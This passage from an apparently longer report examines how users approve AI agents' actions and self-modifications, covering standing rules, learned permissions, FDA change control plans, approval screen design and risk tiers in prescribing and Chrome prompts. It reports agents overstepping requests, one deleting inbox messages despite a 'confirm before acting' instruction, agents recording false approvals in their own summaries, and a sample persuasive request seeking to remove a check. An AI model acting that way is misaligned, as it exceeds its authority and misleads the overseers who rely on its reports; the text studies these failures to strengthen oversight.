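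## Getting approval in advance for a range of changes

The office assistant's 13 approval requests a month can all arrive while the user is busy. A standing rule lets the user decide once for a whole class of changes, and the system then applies that decision to each one. The user can usually choose to allow the class, be asked each time, or forbid it. Examples of standing rules are "Save my formatting preferences without asking" and "Never save anything about my health".

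Standing rules could reduce interruptions and improve decisions. The user can make one decision instead of dozens, at a time when no unfinished task is waiting on the answer. A firm refusal also stays in force on days when the user is tired. But the user has to decide about changes they haven't seen yet, which is difficult.

### An experiment with user-written rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested standing rules on 113 US residents who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands, and all saw the same 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for: calling the airport, adding travel insurance, buying a lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet, posting publicly about the trip,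 reading bank transactions and reading private messages.

Each participant used one of three designs. In the first, participants allowed or denied each action. In the second, an automatic reviewer let 8 necessary actions through and sent the other 10, including all the overreach, to the participant. In the third, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four classes: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, belonged to none of these classes and ran automatically.

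| | Approval of every action | Automatic reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach requests that participants approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automatic reviewer, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants with standing rules saw far fewer requests than those who approved every action, but setting the rules took up much of the time saved, and the remaining difference in time could be due to chance.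 Yan expects the saving to grow over time because people set the rules only once.

Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so a designer who asked users whether they felt in control would not have learned that one design protected them less.

### Why the rules blocked so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule postpones the decision until the action comes up, so most of the overreach came back to participants as ordinary approval requests. The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreach actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31, their "allow" rules let 15 through, and the other 199 produced requests. Participants approved 133 of those requests, which accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that the assistant carried out.

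For private information, "never" gave stronger protection than "ask". Both actions in that class were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything useful. Of the 35 participants, 10 chose "never" and 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable because participants didn't know which actions were coming. The other three classes mixed necessary actions with overreach, so neither "allow" nor "never" fitted them well.

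People also find it easier to refuse something in general than when an agent asks for it. Salerno and colleagues surveyed software practitioners, and 59% said they would never let an agent have their email or other personal information. About half that share of Yan's participants chose "never" for private information. The two groups had different backgrounds and answered different questions, but Yan found a similar gap between the same people's earlier answers and their later decisions. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about examples of each class. They later received 56 requests for the kind of overreach they had said the assistant should never do, and they approved 24.

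The few firm rules did slightly more good than harm. If participants had approved the 199 requests at the same 40% rate as the group asked to approve each action, the standing rules would have blocked 61% of the overreach, about the same as in that group. The rules blocked less than this because participants approved a larger share of the requests they saw.

Yan's experiment can't show why participants approved a larger share of requests. Part of the reason may be that people who had chosen "never" didn't see those requests, which left the more willing participants to answer. But even if participants would have refused every action that their rules settled, removing those actions would have raised the approval rate from 40% to only about 50%, well short of the 67% observed. Perhaps people felt that their rules were already protecting them, or took a request as a sign that the action was within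 the rules. The designs also differed in when people decided and how many requests they saw, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result doesn't depend on them. Among people recruited before that, the gap between the standing-rules group and the group asked to approve each action was 25.0 points. Not all overreach is harmful, and even in the group asked to approve each action, 88% allowed the call to the airport, which many people would consider helpful. The groups still differ without that call, with approval rates of 32% for that group and 61% for the standing-rules group. The study lasted about 11 minutes and put no real money or messages at risk.

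These were actions rather than self-modifications. "Ask" might be even more popular for self-modifications, because most people can imagine what "spending money" covers but few could list what an assistant might write in its memory. If a designer offers the same three options for every class, many of the approval requests will probably come back. Yan suggests showing people examples of what would trigger a request, and how often, before they choose "ask".

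### Rules that grow too broad

People who approve a class of changes in advance often allow too much. Claude Code's users can write rules that let it run particular shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule. It also reports that 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow any command that runs an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule also allows almost anything, because Python will run whatever program the agent writes.

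Anthropic doesn't say whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows almost anything. If they are shares of users with a rule, about half did. Anthropic says the share is growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. The figures don't show how often a broad rule let something harmful through.

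Users probably write broad rules because a rule for one exact command seldom matches the next one, so the requests continue until they write something wider. Many also make these decisions mid-task. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Someone who creates a rule to get rid of a dialog skips the calm deliberation that standing rules are supposed to allow.

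Broad rules also stay in effect over time. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 research papers and open-source systems and finds that few let users edit or withdraw a permission they have granted. Most of the five commercial agents it also surveys do, but users still have to remember that an old rule exists.

Anthropic now limits what users can approve in advance. When Claude Code's automatic reviewer is on, the program suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, because such a rule would let commands skip the reviewer. The rule applies again when the user switches to another mode. The reviewer is also designed never to approve some actions, such as sending private code or passwords outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to switch modes or run the command themselves.

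### Rules learned from past decisions

A system can infer rules from people's earlier approvals and refusals instead of asking them to write the rules. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that does this. Hedwig first applies any firm limits the developer has set, such as never editing a particular folder. A statistical model then scores each proposed action using 13 features, including the size of the change, how much else it could affect, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. In their demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 went ahead silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead but appeared in a summary, and those below 0.20 needed approval. Developers can withdraw trust from one topic without erasing everything else Hedwig has learned.

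Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on 11 operations with two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive. For the cautious developer, a language model had judged that 4 changes needed approval. Hedwig asked about all 4, plus 2 that didn't need it. Claude Code, given written instructions to ask about such changes, asked about only 2 of the 4. For the permissive developer, Hedwig made 4 unnecessary requests. The researchers ran each test once and have not yet studied real users.

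The main objection is that such a system may treat approvals given out of fatigue as a sign of trust. In Hedwig's test, an approval rate of 90% or more switched on a preference for fewer requests. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests, so a typical user would reach that threshold whether or not they read the requests. Hedwig also records how carefully a developer reviews changes, which might help distinguish trust from fatigue, but nobody has tested whether it does. Hedwig does not yet account for whether a change can be reversed.

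In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 participants whether an agent could share particular data in situations such as filing taxes or booking a trip. Participants could answer "always", "yes, but ask next time", "no, but ask next time" or "never". A language model then predicted each person's decisions from their earlier ones and from those of people with similar preferences. It was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time on the quarter of cases where it was most confident.

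That accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Wu and colleagues tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers, which were less than half of the total, so the test left out the cases that people preferred to decide individually. About 69% of the tested answers were "always", so a program that shared everything would have scored about 69%. With no record of a person's earlier decisions, the model scored 66.9%. Even with a full record, it would have shared 15.2% of the data that people wanted to withhold.

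A prediction can also match a user's choice when the choice is a mistake. When participants wrongly believed that the agent needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A system that learned from those answers would repeat the mistake without giving users another chance to notice it.

It is safer for a system to suggest preferences it has learned than to apply them automatically. Yan proposes that if someone keeps approving messages to the same colleague, the system should offer a rule for that colleague while still asking about new recipients. The user then makes a deliberate decision about a narrow class of actions. A system could reasonably start asking more often without the user's confirmation, because unnecessary questions only waste time.

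### How the FDA approves changes to medical AI in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more demanding form of advance approval. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is a heavy burden for AI software that improves through repeated retraining. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews certain future changes along with the device, and the manufacturer can later make them without another application.

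The current version of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) dates from August 2025. It keeps the three parts that the December 2024 version sets out in detail:

- **The description of modifications** lists the specific changes that the manufacturer plans and the performance each should achieve.
- **The modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each change, including the results it must achieve before release.
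- **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

Suppose a company wants to retrain software that assesses skin lesions on pictures from a new type of camera. Its plan would name this retraining, describe the new data and set the accuracy the software must reach. The company would then test the retrained software on images not used for training, generally from different clinics. If the software passed, the company could release it and document the change. If it failed, or if the company wanted to make a significant change outside the plan, the company would probably need new authorisation before release. Changing the plan generally needs authorisation too, so a company can't loosen its own limits. A company that departs from its plan can face legal action, including seizure of the device.

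Advance approval doesn't remove the need to tell users about changes. The FDA recommends that the labelling state that the device has a pre-approved plan for changes and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. As the manufacturer makes changes, it should describe them, report the device's current performance and explain how users will learn of updates, for example through a version history. These are recommendations, although the law also imposes duties on manufacturers. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) confirms that the current version of the guidance also covers labelling and the changes that still need a new application.

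An assistant's user is in a much weaker position than the FDA to approve changes in advance. The FDA has specialists who can question a plan before they accept it, and a manufacturer can measure its software against cases with known answers. Nobody has a set of known answers for one person's preferences. An agent's standing rule can still follow the FDA's practice of approving a class of changes together with a test that every change must pass, but a rule such as "allow memory entries" includes no test.

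### A standing rule for the office assistant's memory

A usable standing rule specifies a class of changes, sets limits that a program can check, and has an expiry date. The draft below covers the office assistant's memory entries.

| Part of the rule | Draft |
|---|---|
| Class | The assistant may save entries about meeting times, document formats and current projects without asking. |
| Limits | Each entry must come from the user's own messages, name the kind of task it applies to, and affect only the user's own work. The assistant may save no more than 30 entries a day. |
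| Never | The assistant may not save entries about anyone's health, personality or private finances. |
| Everything else | The assistant may use the information for the current task but may not save it unless the user asks. |
| Expiry | The rule and each entry saved under it expire after 90 days unless the user renews them. |

The assistant saves about 16 entries on a normal working day, so the limit of 30 would matter only if something unusual happened, such as a fault that made it save the same note repeatedly. The "everything else" line doesn't default to "ask" because that would bring back the requests the rule is meant to replace. As a result, the assistant will forget some useful things. Expiry also means that the user may have to repeat a preference that hasn't changed. When the rule is due for renewal, the assistant should show examples of what it saved under the rule, and the rule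 should lapse if the user doesn't respond.

Some changes are too consequential for any "allow" rule to cover:

- changes to the standing rules themselves, including their expiry dates
- changes that need individual approval because nobody could undo their consequences, or because they widen the agent's authority or weaken oversight
- changes that the user can't judge, such as a skill containing a long script

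All 13 of the office assistant's monthly approval requests concern changes on this list, so "allow" rules would not remove any of them. A "never" rule could, because it can cover any change on the list. Someone who never wants the assistant to share documents outside the company can decide that once. "Allow" rules are mainly useful for setting boundaries on the other 318 memory entries, which would otherwise take effect without the user having a say.

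The draft would have stopped several of the bad notes described earlier. Grush's pretend shareholding came up almost six months later, when the note would already have passed its 90-day expiry date. "Prefers short, simple answers" fails the limits because it doesn't name a kind of task, and a note that the user gets anxious easily is in the "never" class. "The user doesn't want to be asked about routine mail" needs individual approval because it removes a check. But the draft would allow a note that gets the user's meeting hours wrong, because it limits the kinds of notes the assistant can save but doesn't check whether they are true.

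The program that runs the assistant has to enforce the rule, since an agent may ignore an instruction. Yan cites a researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her inbox. Simple limits such as the daily maximum are easy to enforce, but deciding whether a note concerns someone's personality requires an automatic reviewer, which will make mistakes. Yan tested a similar reviewer that read the descriptions of 120 software tools, many of them difficult cases, and sorted the tools into classes. When a "never" rule applied to a class, the reviewer let through 14% of the tools in that class. At that rate, the office assistant would save about one in seven of the notes its user had ruled out, and the user would need some way to find and delete them.

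## Writing an approval request that users can judge

Standing rules don't remove any of the office assistant's 13 monthly approval requests. The user has time to read that many, but reading a request doesn't help if it leaves out what they need to know. Zhong and colleagues found that 31 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files were partly due to prompts that showed users a command but not what it would do to their files.

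### Organising the facts around consequences

A request can also look harmless when the problem lies in an earlier step. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Partway through, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that sending the file would break their instruction.

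Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, around four principles:

- Restate what the user wanted. The screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so the user doesn't have to remember it.
- Show the exact action. The tool, file and recipient come from a monitoring program's record, not from the agent's description. If any of them changes after the review, the system checks again.
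- Combine the consequences of separate steps. A single statement explains that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and that the auditor would receive it.
- Make every claim checkable. The statement links to the recorded events behind it, and the screen marks any missing evidence as missing.

The screen describes the effect but doesn't label it a violation, so the user still has to make the judgement.

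To test the design, 80 unpaid volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests. Half of the requests were harmful. The volunteers were split into four groups of 20, each using a different interface. The simplest interface gave a short description of the action, and the next added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a full log in time order. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organised them around consequences.

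| | Short description | Exact details | Full log | Consent ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Harmless requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension score | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of reorganising it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger probably helps, but the study is too small to rule out that it makes no difference.

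People made better decisions with the ledger than with the short description, but their median time roughly doubled and they rated the work as considerably more demanding. At 33 seconds each, the office assistant's 13 requests would take about 7 minutes a month, which is manageable. If all 400 of its changes needed approval, reviewing them this way would take 3.7 hours.

People also refused slightly more harmless requests. Suppose 1 of the month's 13 requests is harmful. At the study's rates, a user who sees short descriptions would stop an average of 0.45 harmful changes and refuse 1.0 harmless ones, while a user who sees the ledger would stop 0.76 and refuse 1.7. The extra refusals are worth it for self-modifications, because the assistant can usually keep working without the change. But 0.76 is probably too high, because half of the requests in the study were harmful, and people miss more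 problems when they are rare.

The ledger didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the ledger or the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and that a small diagram might work better. They also warn that a confident but wrong statement could mislead users, though they haven't tested this yet. The monitoring program does make mistakes. In a separate test without human reviewers, it flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and reported insufficient evidence for the other 6.

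### Warnings that interrupt and warnings that reassure

Interrupting people makes them more likely to notice a problem, but only if they can check it easily. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 303 people who used agents for tasks such as choosing a job candidate, without knowing that the agents would mislead them. Some saw a disclaimer once at the start, others saw a small reminder beside every answer, and a third group got an alert that stopped their work when the agent's output looked suspicious.

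Only 24% of people noticed the disclaimer. Afterwards, 8.6% of those who had received it said they had noticed, or might have noticed, something unusual in the agent's output, compared with 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. Only 2.7% with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert could explain what had gone wrong. The size of these differences is uncertain because the paper gives the group sizes as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. The experiment also had no group without a warning.

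The alert helped most when people could check the result quickly. When the agent wrote a cover letter, 40% of people who saw the alert noticed a problem, compared with 6.3% of those who saw the disclaimer. For a web search, the figures were 50% and 9.8%. But when people had to check travel options or email, only 15% noticed a problem with the alert, compared with 7.9% for travel and 9.3% for email with the disclaimer. An approval request already interrupts the user, so designers will gain more by making the evidence easy to check than by making the request more noticeable.

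Warnings can also make people trust an agent too much. Participants who missed the problem often reported more trust in agents after seeing the reminders or alerts. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". An approval request could have the same effect if the user takes it as proof that the assistant is careful. It should therefore leave out reassurances such as "Checked for safety" unless it describes what the check covered.

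### Compliance without understanding

A warning can change what people do without helping them understand the danger. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) rewrote Chrome's warning about insecure connections. The old text explained that the computer's operating system didn't trust the issuer of the site's security certificate. The new text was headed "Your connection is not private" and warned that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords.

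The researchers collected 7,537 survey responses about this text and the warnings from other browsers. When asked what might happen if someone ignored the warning while checking email, 49.2% of people who saw the new text correctly answered that a hacker might read the email, compared with 37.7% for Chrome's old text. But the question had only two possible answers, so people who saw the new text did no better than if they had guessed. Most people also overestimated how much of their data was at risk, whichever text they saw.

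A field experiment then separated the effect of the words from that of the layout. Users obeyed 30.9% of warnings with the old text and layout, 32.1% with the new text in the old layout, and 58.3% with the new text in a new layout. The new layout made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the option to continue behind a link marked "Advanced". After Google released the design to everyone, users obeyed 62% of warnings, up from 37%, and they still obeyed 61% several months later. Most users saw no more than one such warning a month, so this stability may not apply to someone who gets 13 requests.

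The "Allow" and "Refuse" buttons should look alike. Steering people towards one answer makes sense when the designer knows which answer is safe. Turning back from an insecure website is nearly always safe, but most of the office assistant's requests concern harmless and often useful changes. Users would refuse many of these if the "Refuse" button were brighter, and making "Allow" brighter would defeat the purpose of asking.

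Felt and colleagues partly blame the poor comprehension on conflicting advice. Experts recommend that warnings be short and free of jargon but also describe the risk precisely, and the researchers chose brevity. Better wording may still help. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* describes a later Firefox warning that used plainer language and included a section headed "What can you do about it?" It reports that the warning met the company's goals for both comprehension and safe choices. An assistant's requests can be precise without technical terms because they concern the user's own mail and meetings.

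Explaining why an agent requests a change is risky because the explanation's tone and presentation may sway the user's decision. *Permission Rationales in the Web Ecosystem* (Elbitar, Khodayari et al., 2025) compared features of the explanations websites give when they ask for access to things like a user's camera or location with Chrome's records of how users responded. Approval rates were 8 percentage points higher with a neutral explanation than with none, and 18 points higher with a positive one. They were 41 points higher when the explanation covered the page before or during the browser's request, and 9 points lower when the website offered an alternative to granting permission.

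No wording feature in the study made people significantly more likely to find the decision easy. People who saw an explanation in a dialog before the request tended to be more annoyed and to find the decision harder. Approval was also 20 points lower when websites warned users what they would lose by refusing, but only five pages in that analysis did so. The study is exploratory and can't show that the explanations caused the differences. Websites that explain their requests may have better reasons for asking.

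An agent that writes its own approval request is arguing for a change it has already decided to make, and a cheerful explanation could easily get a bad change approved. The request should give the user the evidence behind the change without trying to persuade them.

### Waiting for a natural break

Even a well-written request will get little attention if it arrives at a bad moment. People perform worse when they try to do two things at once, an effect psychologists call dual-task interference. *More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) measured this effect on responses to security messages. In a brain scanner, 24 people used rules they had just learned to accept or reject software permissions. They responded incorrectly to 22.9% of the warnings while holding a seven-digit code in memory, compared with 8.8% when the warning came after they had recalled the code and 7.4%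 when they had no memory task.

A second experiment tested the timing of a real Chrome message offering to remove unwanted software. The 856 participants believed their job was to watch a short video and describe it for an archive. Each saw the message once, at one of nine moments.

| When the message appeared | Share who ignored it |
|---|---|
| While waiting for a page to load | 22% |
| While waiting for the website to process the video | 24% |
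| After the video | 44% |
| When the first page opened | 45% |
| When moving to another website | 46% |
| While moving the mouse to close the page | 74% |
| While typing | 78% |
| During the video | 79% |
| While copying a confirmation code | 87% |

Participants ignored the message least when they had nothing to do but wait. Agents often keep users waiting, so the office assistant could ask about a change to its instructions while it prepares a document the user requested. It should not save its questions for the end of the day, since most people ignored the message when they were about to close the page.

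Delaying an approval request is also safer than delaying a notice, because it usually only postpones the benefit of the change. But the assistant should not present several delayed requests at the same break.

The online experiment measured attention rather than good judgement, because any click counted as a response, even "Dismiss". Participants who answered during a break moved the mouse more slowly and less directly, which Jenkins and colleagues interpret as a sign of thought. The scanner experiment is better evidence that timing improves decisions, but it was small. Neither experiment shows whether well-timed messages keep working after months of use.

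### What to show about a self-modification

A request to approve a self-modification should start with its main effect, then show the old and new text side by side. In *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard for agent memory, the system compares a proposed memory with what the agent has already stored, shows a person the difference, and saves the change only if they approve. Deleting and merging memories also require this step, which matters because removing an instruction like "Ask before sending" could do more harm than adding most new entries.

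An approval request may need to show more than the changed words. *AgentClick* (2026), which describes a review tool for coding agents, notes that a list of additions and deletions can be hard to judge without the surrounding text. The tool lets users open the whole file, see each change in place, and approve some parts but not others. In an assistant's instructions, the surrounding text might include a rule that contradicts the new line.

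The request also needs four pieces of information that the text doesn't contain:

- the evidence that prompted the change, such as a message from the user, with its date
- the tasks it would affect, preferably with recent examples
- how to undo it, including any consequences that nobody could reverse
- earlier changes that alter what this one would do

Earlier changes matter because they can affect what a new change allows. An assistant might save a note that supplier invoices count as routine mail, and later propose to answer routine mail without checking with the user. Each change looks minor, but together they let the assistant reply to suppliers about money without the user seeing the reply.

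The user should be able to narrow a change as well as accept or refuse it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes existing tools that let users edit an action before approving it, or attach comments to their approval. *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly lets developers edit each memory proposed for a coding agent and limit it to one session, one project or their own work in general.

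In a study of 132 people, those who used MemoSync did better on programming tasks than those who relied on automatic memory or maintained memory files themselves. They checked and corrected much more, yet reported no heavier workload. MemoSync also shows which memories the agent is using for each answer, so it's unclear from the study how much of the benefit came from reviewing proposed changes. Developers may also be more willing than office workers to manage an assistant's memory.

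### Taking the facts from an independent record

An agent's account of what the user has allowed can be wrong. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied the summaries that agents write for themselves when a long task no longer fits in the model's working context. In one test, a person approved renaming a file and later withdrew the approval. The agent wrote in its summary that the person had approved the change with a condition, and in two of four runs the agent that continued from this summary renamed the file.

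Such errors were rare in the two small open models that Chu tested on new examples. False approvals appeared in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's, and invented restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4%. These are minimum estimates, because reviewers read only the summaries that a program had flagged. But false approvals could lead to unauthorised actions, which fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs when Chu replaced the false approvals with neutral text. Chu chose to combine those runs after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

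The program that runs the office assistant should fill in the old text, the new text, the dates and the earlier changes in each approval request, using a log that the assistant cannot edit. The log should contain the user's messages, the assistant's actions and every version of its files. If the assistant wrote its own requests, a false memory such as "the user agreed to this in March" could appear as evidence for the next change.

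The consent ledger can trace which data went into a file, but no record shows how an assistant will interpret "routine mail" next month. A separate model could estimate this by applying the proposed instruction to last month's mail. The request should label the result as an estimate and link to the messages so that the user can check the model's interpretation.

### A bad request and a good one

Suppose the office assistant wants to replace an instruction to show the user every reply with "Answer routine mail without checking first". A bad request might read:

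> You've been happy with my replies lately! I'd like to handle routine mail more efficiently and save you time. You'll stay in control.
>
> **Allow** | Not now

The user can't tell from this that the assistant would stop showing them its replies. "Happy with my replies" is the assistant's own interpretation, and "You'll stay in control" is a reassurance that the change would make less true. The bold "Allow" button steers them towards approval. A good request for the same edit would look more like this:

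| Part of the request | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Effect | The assistant would send replies to routine mail, including supplier invoices, without showing you first. |
| Current instruction | "Show the user every reply before sending it." You asked for this on 2 March. |
| Proposed instruction | "Answer routine mail without checking first." |
| What prompted it | You approved the last 20 replies, 3 of them after making corrections. You have not asked the assistant to stop showing you replies. |
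| Mail affected | About 45 messages a month, including 6 invoices (estimated from last month's mail; open the list). |
| Related change | On 14 May, the assistant added invoices to its list of routine mail. |
| Undoing it | You can restore the current instruction at any time. You can't take back replies already sent. |
| Choices | Keep showing me every reply / Send only meeting confirmations without showing me / Send all routine mail without showing me |

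This version is much longer, but most people could read it in about half a minute, roughly as long as a decision took with the consent ledger. The three corrected replies give the user a concrete reason to hesitate, because the agent would have sent them uncorrected under the new instruction. The middle choice lets the user save time on meeting confirmations without giving up control of the invoices.

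The same format would work less well for a note such as "prefers short, simple answers", because it wouldn't show what the answers would leave out. Here, the request could include two answers to one of the user's recent questions, one written with the note and one without it.

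## Sorting changes into risk tiers

A good approval request takes about half a minute to read, so the office assistant's user has time for only a few. A designer can sort changes into risk tiers, so that serious changes interrupt the user, moderate ones appear quietly on the screen, and minor ones only go into a record. This works only if the tiers differ in practice and most changes end up in the right tier.

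### Tiers in hospital prescribing

Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact dangerously, and doctors override most of these alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts in 2020. Many of these overrides may have been reasonable, because the two most common reasons doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended.

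*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One hospital's software displayed alerts differently according to severity and did not let doctors override the most severe ones. The other hospital's software did not distinguish alerts by severity.

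| | Without tiers | With tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts studied | 39,474 | 31,876 |
| All alerts accepted | 10% | 29% |
| Most severe alerts accepted | 34% | 100% |
| Moderately severe alerts accepted | 10% | 29% |

The 100% figure doesn't show whether doctors paid attention, because the software left them no choice. The moderately severe alerts are more informative, since doctors at both hospitals could override them but accepted nearly three times as many at the hospital with tiered alerts. However, doctors weren't randomly assigned to the hospitals, so other differences between the two may explain part of the gap.

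Accepting more alerts also doesn't prove that patients were safer. Paterno and colleagues measured only responses to alerts. The systematic review *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support* separates measures like response rates from actual harm, such as injuries and deaths, and lists five studies that used harm as their main outcome.

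Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied 123,914 prescriptions that a Shanghai hospital's software had flagged in 2024. The lowest tier, a reminder that needed no response, stopped 1.0% of the prescriptions. The middle tier, which made doctors either revise the prescription or write down a reason for keeping it, stopped 54.2%. The top tier, which required a revision, stopped 96.9%. The tiers covered different kinds of error, so the way the software presented them can't explain the whole difference. But the lowest tier stopped so few prescriptions that a designer should use one like it only for changes that would be tolerable if nobody read the message.

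Reducing the number of alerts helps much less if the serious ones still look like the rest. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a Baltimore hospital that turned off its middle tier of drug interaction alerts. The share of drug orders that produced any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, but doctors' acceptance of alerts rose only from 5.3% to 7.4%. The remaining interaction alerts still appeared in the same window, font and colour as routine messages, such as warnings that a patient was already taking the drug. This fits the finding that people carry habits from routine notifications over to warnings that look similar.

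The designer must also choose how suspicious a change must be to enter a higher tier. *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing*, a systematic review from September 2026, treats the similar choice for drug-interaction warnings as a trade-off between missing real problems and raising false alarms. It describes research suggesting that setting this threshold well matters as much as having an accurate drug database. Likewise, even if an agent's changes are checked by an excellent reviewer, users could stop paying attention if the designer sets it to flag too many of them.

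### Chrome's loud, quiet and quietest prompts

Google has tested tiers in its Chrome browser on far more people than a hospital could. In March 2020, 74% of Chrome's permission prompts were requests from websites to send notifications. Users granted 10% of these requests on desktop and 21% on Android. Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues (2021) therefore designed a quiet prompt, described in *“Shhh...be quiet!” Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome*. On desktop, it showed a crossed-out bell in the address bar, which users could click if they wanted the notifications.

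In an early trial, Chrome showed quiet prompts for every notification request to some users of its test version. Grants fell by 79% to 98%, depending on the design, so the prompts were easy to ignore even for people who might have wanted to accept. The researchers then limited the quiet prompts to websites with very high denial rates and to users who had denied three requests in a row within 28 days.

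They tested this version on more than 40 million users, half of whom kept the old prompt. Denials fell by up to 30%, while the average share of requests that each user granted fell by 5% or less. On Android, the share of requests that users ignored rose from 4% to 20%, which suggests that many people who would have clicked "Block" kept browsing instead. The effect on grants was small partly because most users in the test had not denied three requests in a row, so they did not get the quiet prompt.

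Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t Interrupt Me*, describe a later version that runs a prediction model on the user's own computer or phone. For each request to send notifications or see the user's location, Chrome works through these rules in order:

1. If the website is among those whose requests users grant least often, Chrome shows the "quietest" prompt, a small icon without text.
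2. If the user has chosen quieter messages in the settings, Chrome shows the quiet prompt, which has an icon and a few words.
3. If the user has seen at least four ordinary prompts in the past 28 days, and the model predicts that they are very unlikely to grant this one, Chrome also shows the quiet prompt.
4. Otherwise, Chrome shows the ordinary, "loud" prompt.

Under the four-prompt rule, Chrome doesn't silence requests for people who see less than about one prompt a week. The rule also prevents Chrome from silencing requests forever because of old decisions. As quiet prompts replace loud ones, the number of recent loud prompts falls below four, and they return.

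The model's inputs are the type of permission, how many earlier prompts the user saw and how they responded, whether they had just clicked or typed something, and whether they are on a desktop or mobile device. Google trained it to a precision of at least 95%, meaning users would have granted no more than 5% of the requests it quieted. In data on more than 20 million requests from June 2023, users granted about 1% of them.

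That 1% makes the model look better than it is, because people can't grant a request they haven't seen. Google also surveyed 13,109 people just after they had received a quiet or quietest prompt, and 51% said they had not noticed it. When asked, 25% said they were very or extremely likely to allow the request, though Harbach and colleagues suggest that people's stated intentions may differ from what they would actually do. Only 40% chose a useful first step for overriding Chrome's decision. Of those surveyed, 84% found the feature at least moderately helpful, but only 1.3% of the people invited took the survey.

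Chrome is also making its ordinary prompts less disruptive. *Lighter notification prompts on Android* (Agarwal and Sartori, 2026) announced a notification prompt for version 155 that doesn't block the page and disappears if the user ignores it. Users who miss it can turn notifications on later from the browser's site controls. An agent's expired approval requests could likewise stay available in a list.

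### Why predicted approval is a poor measure of risk

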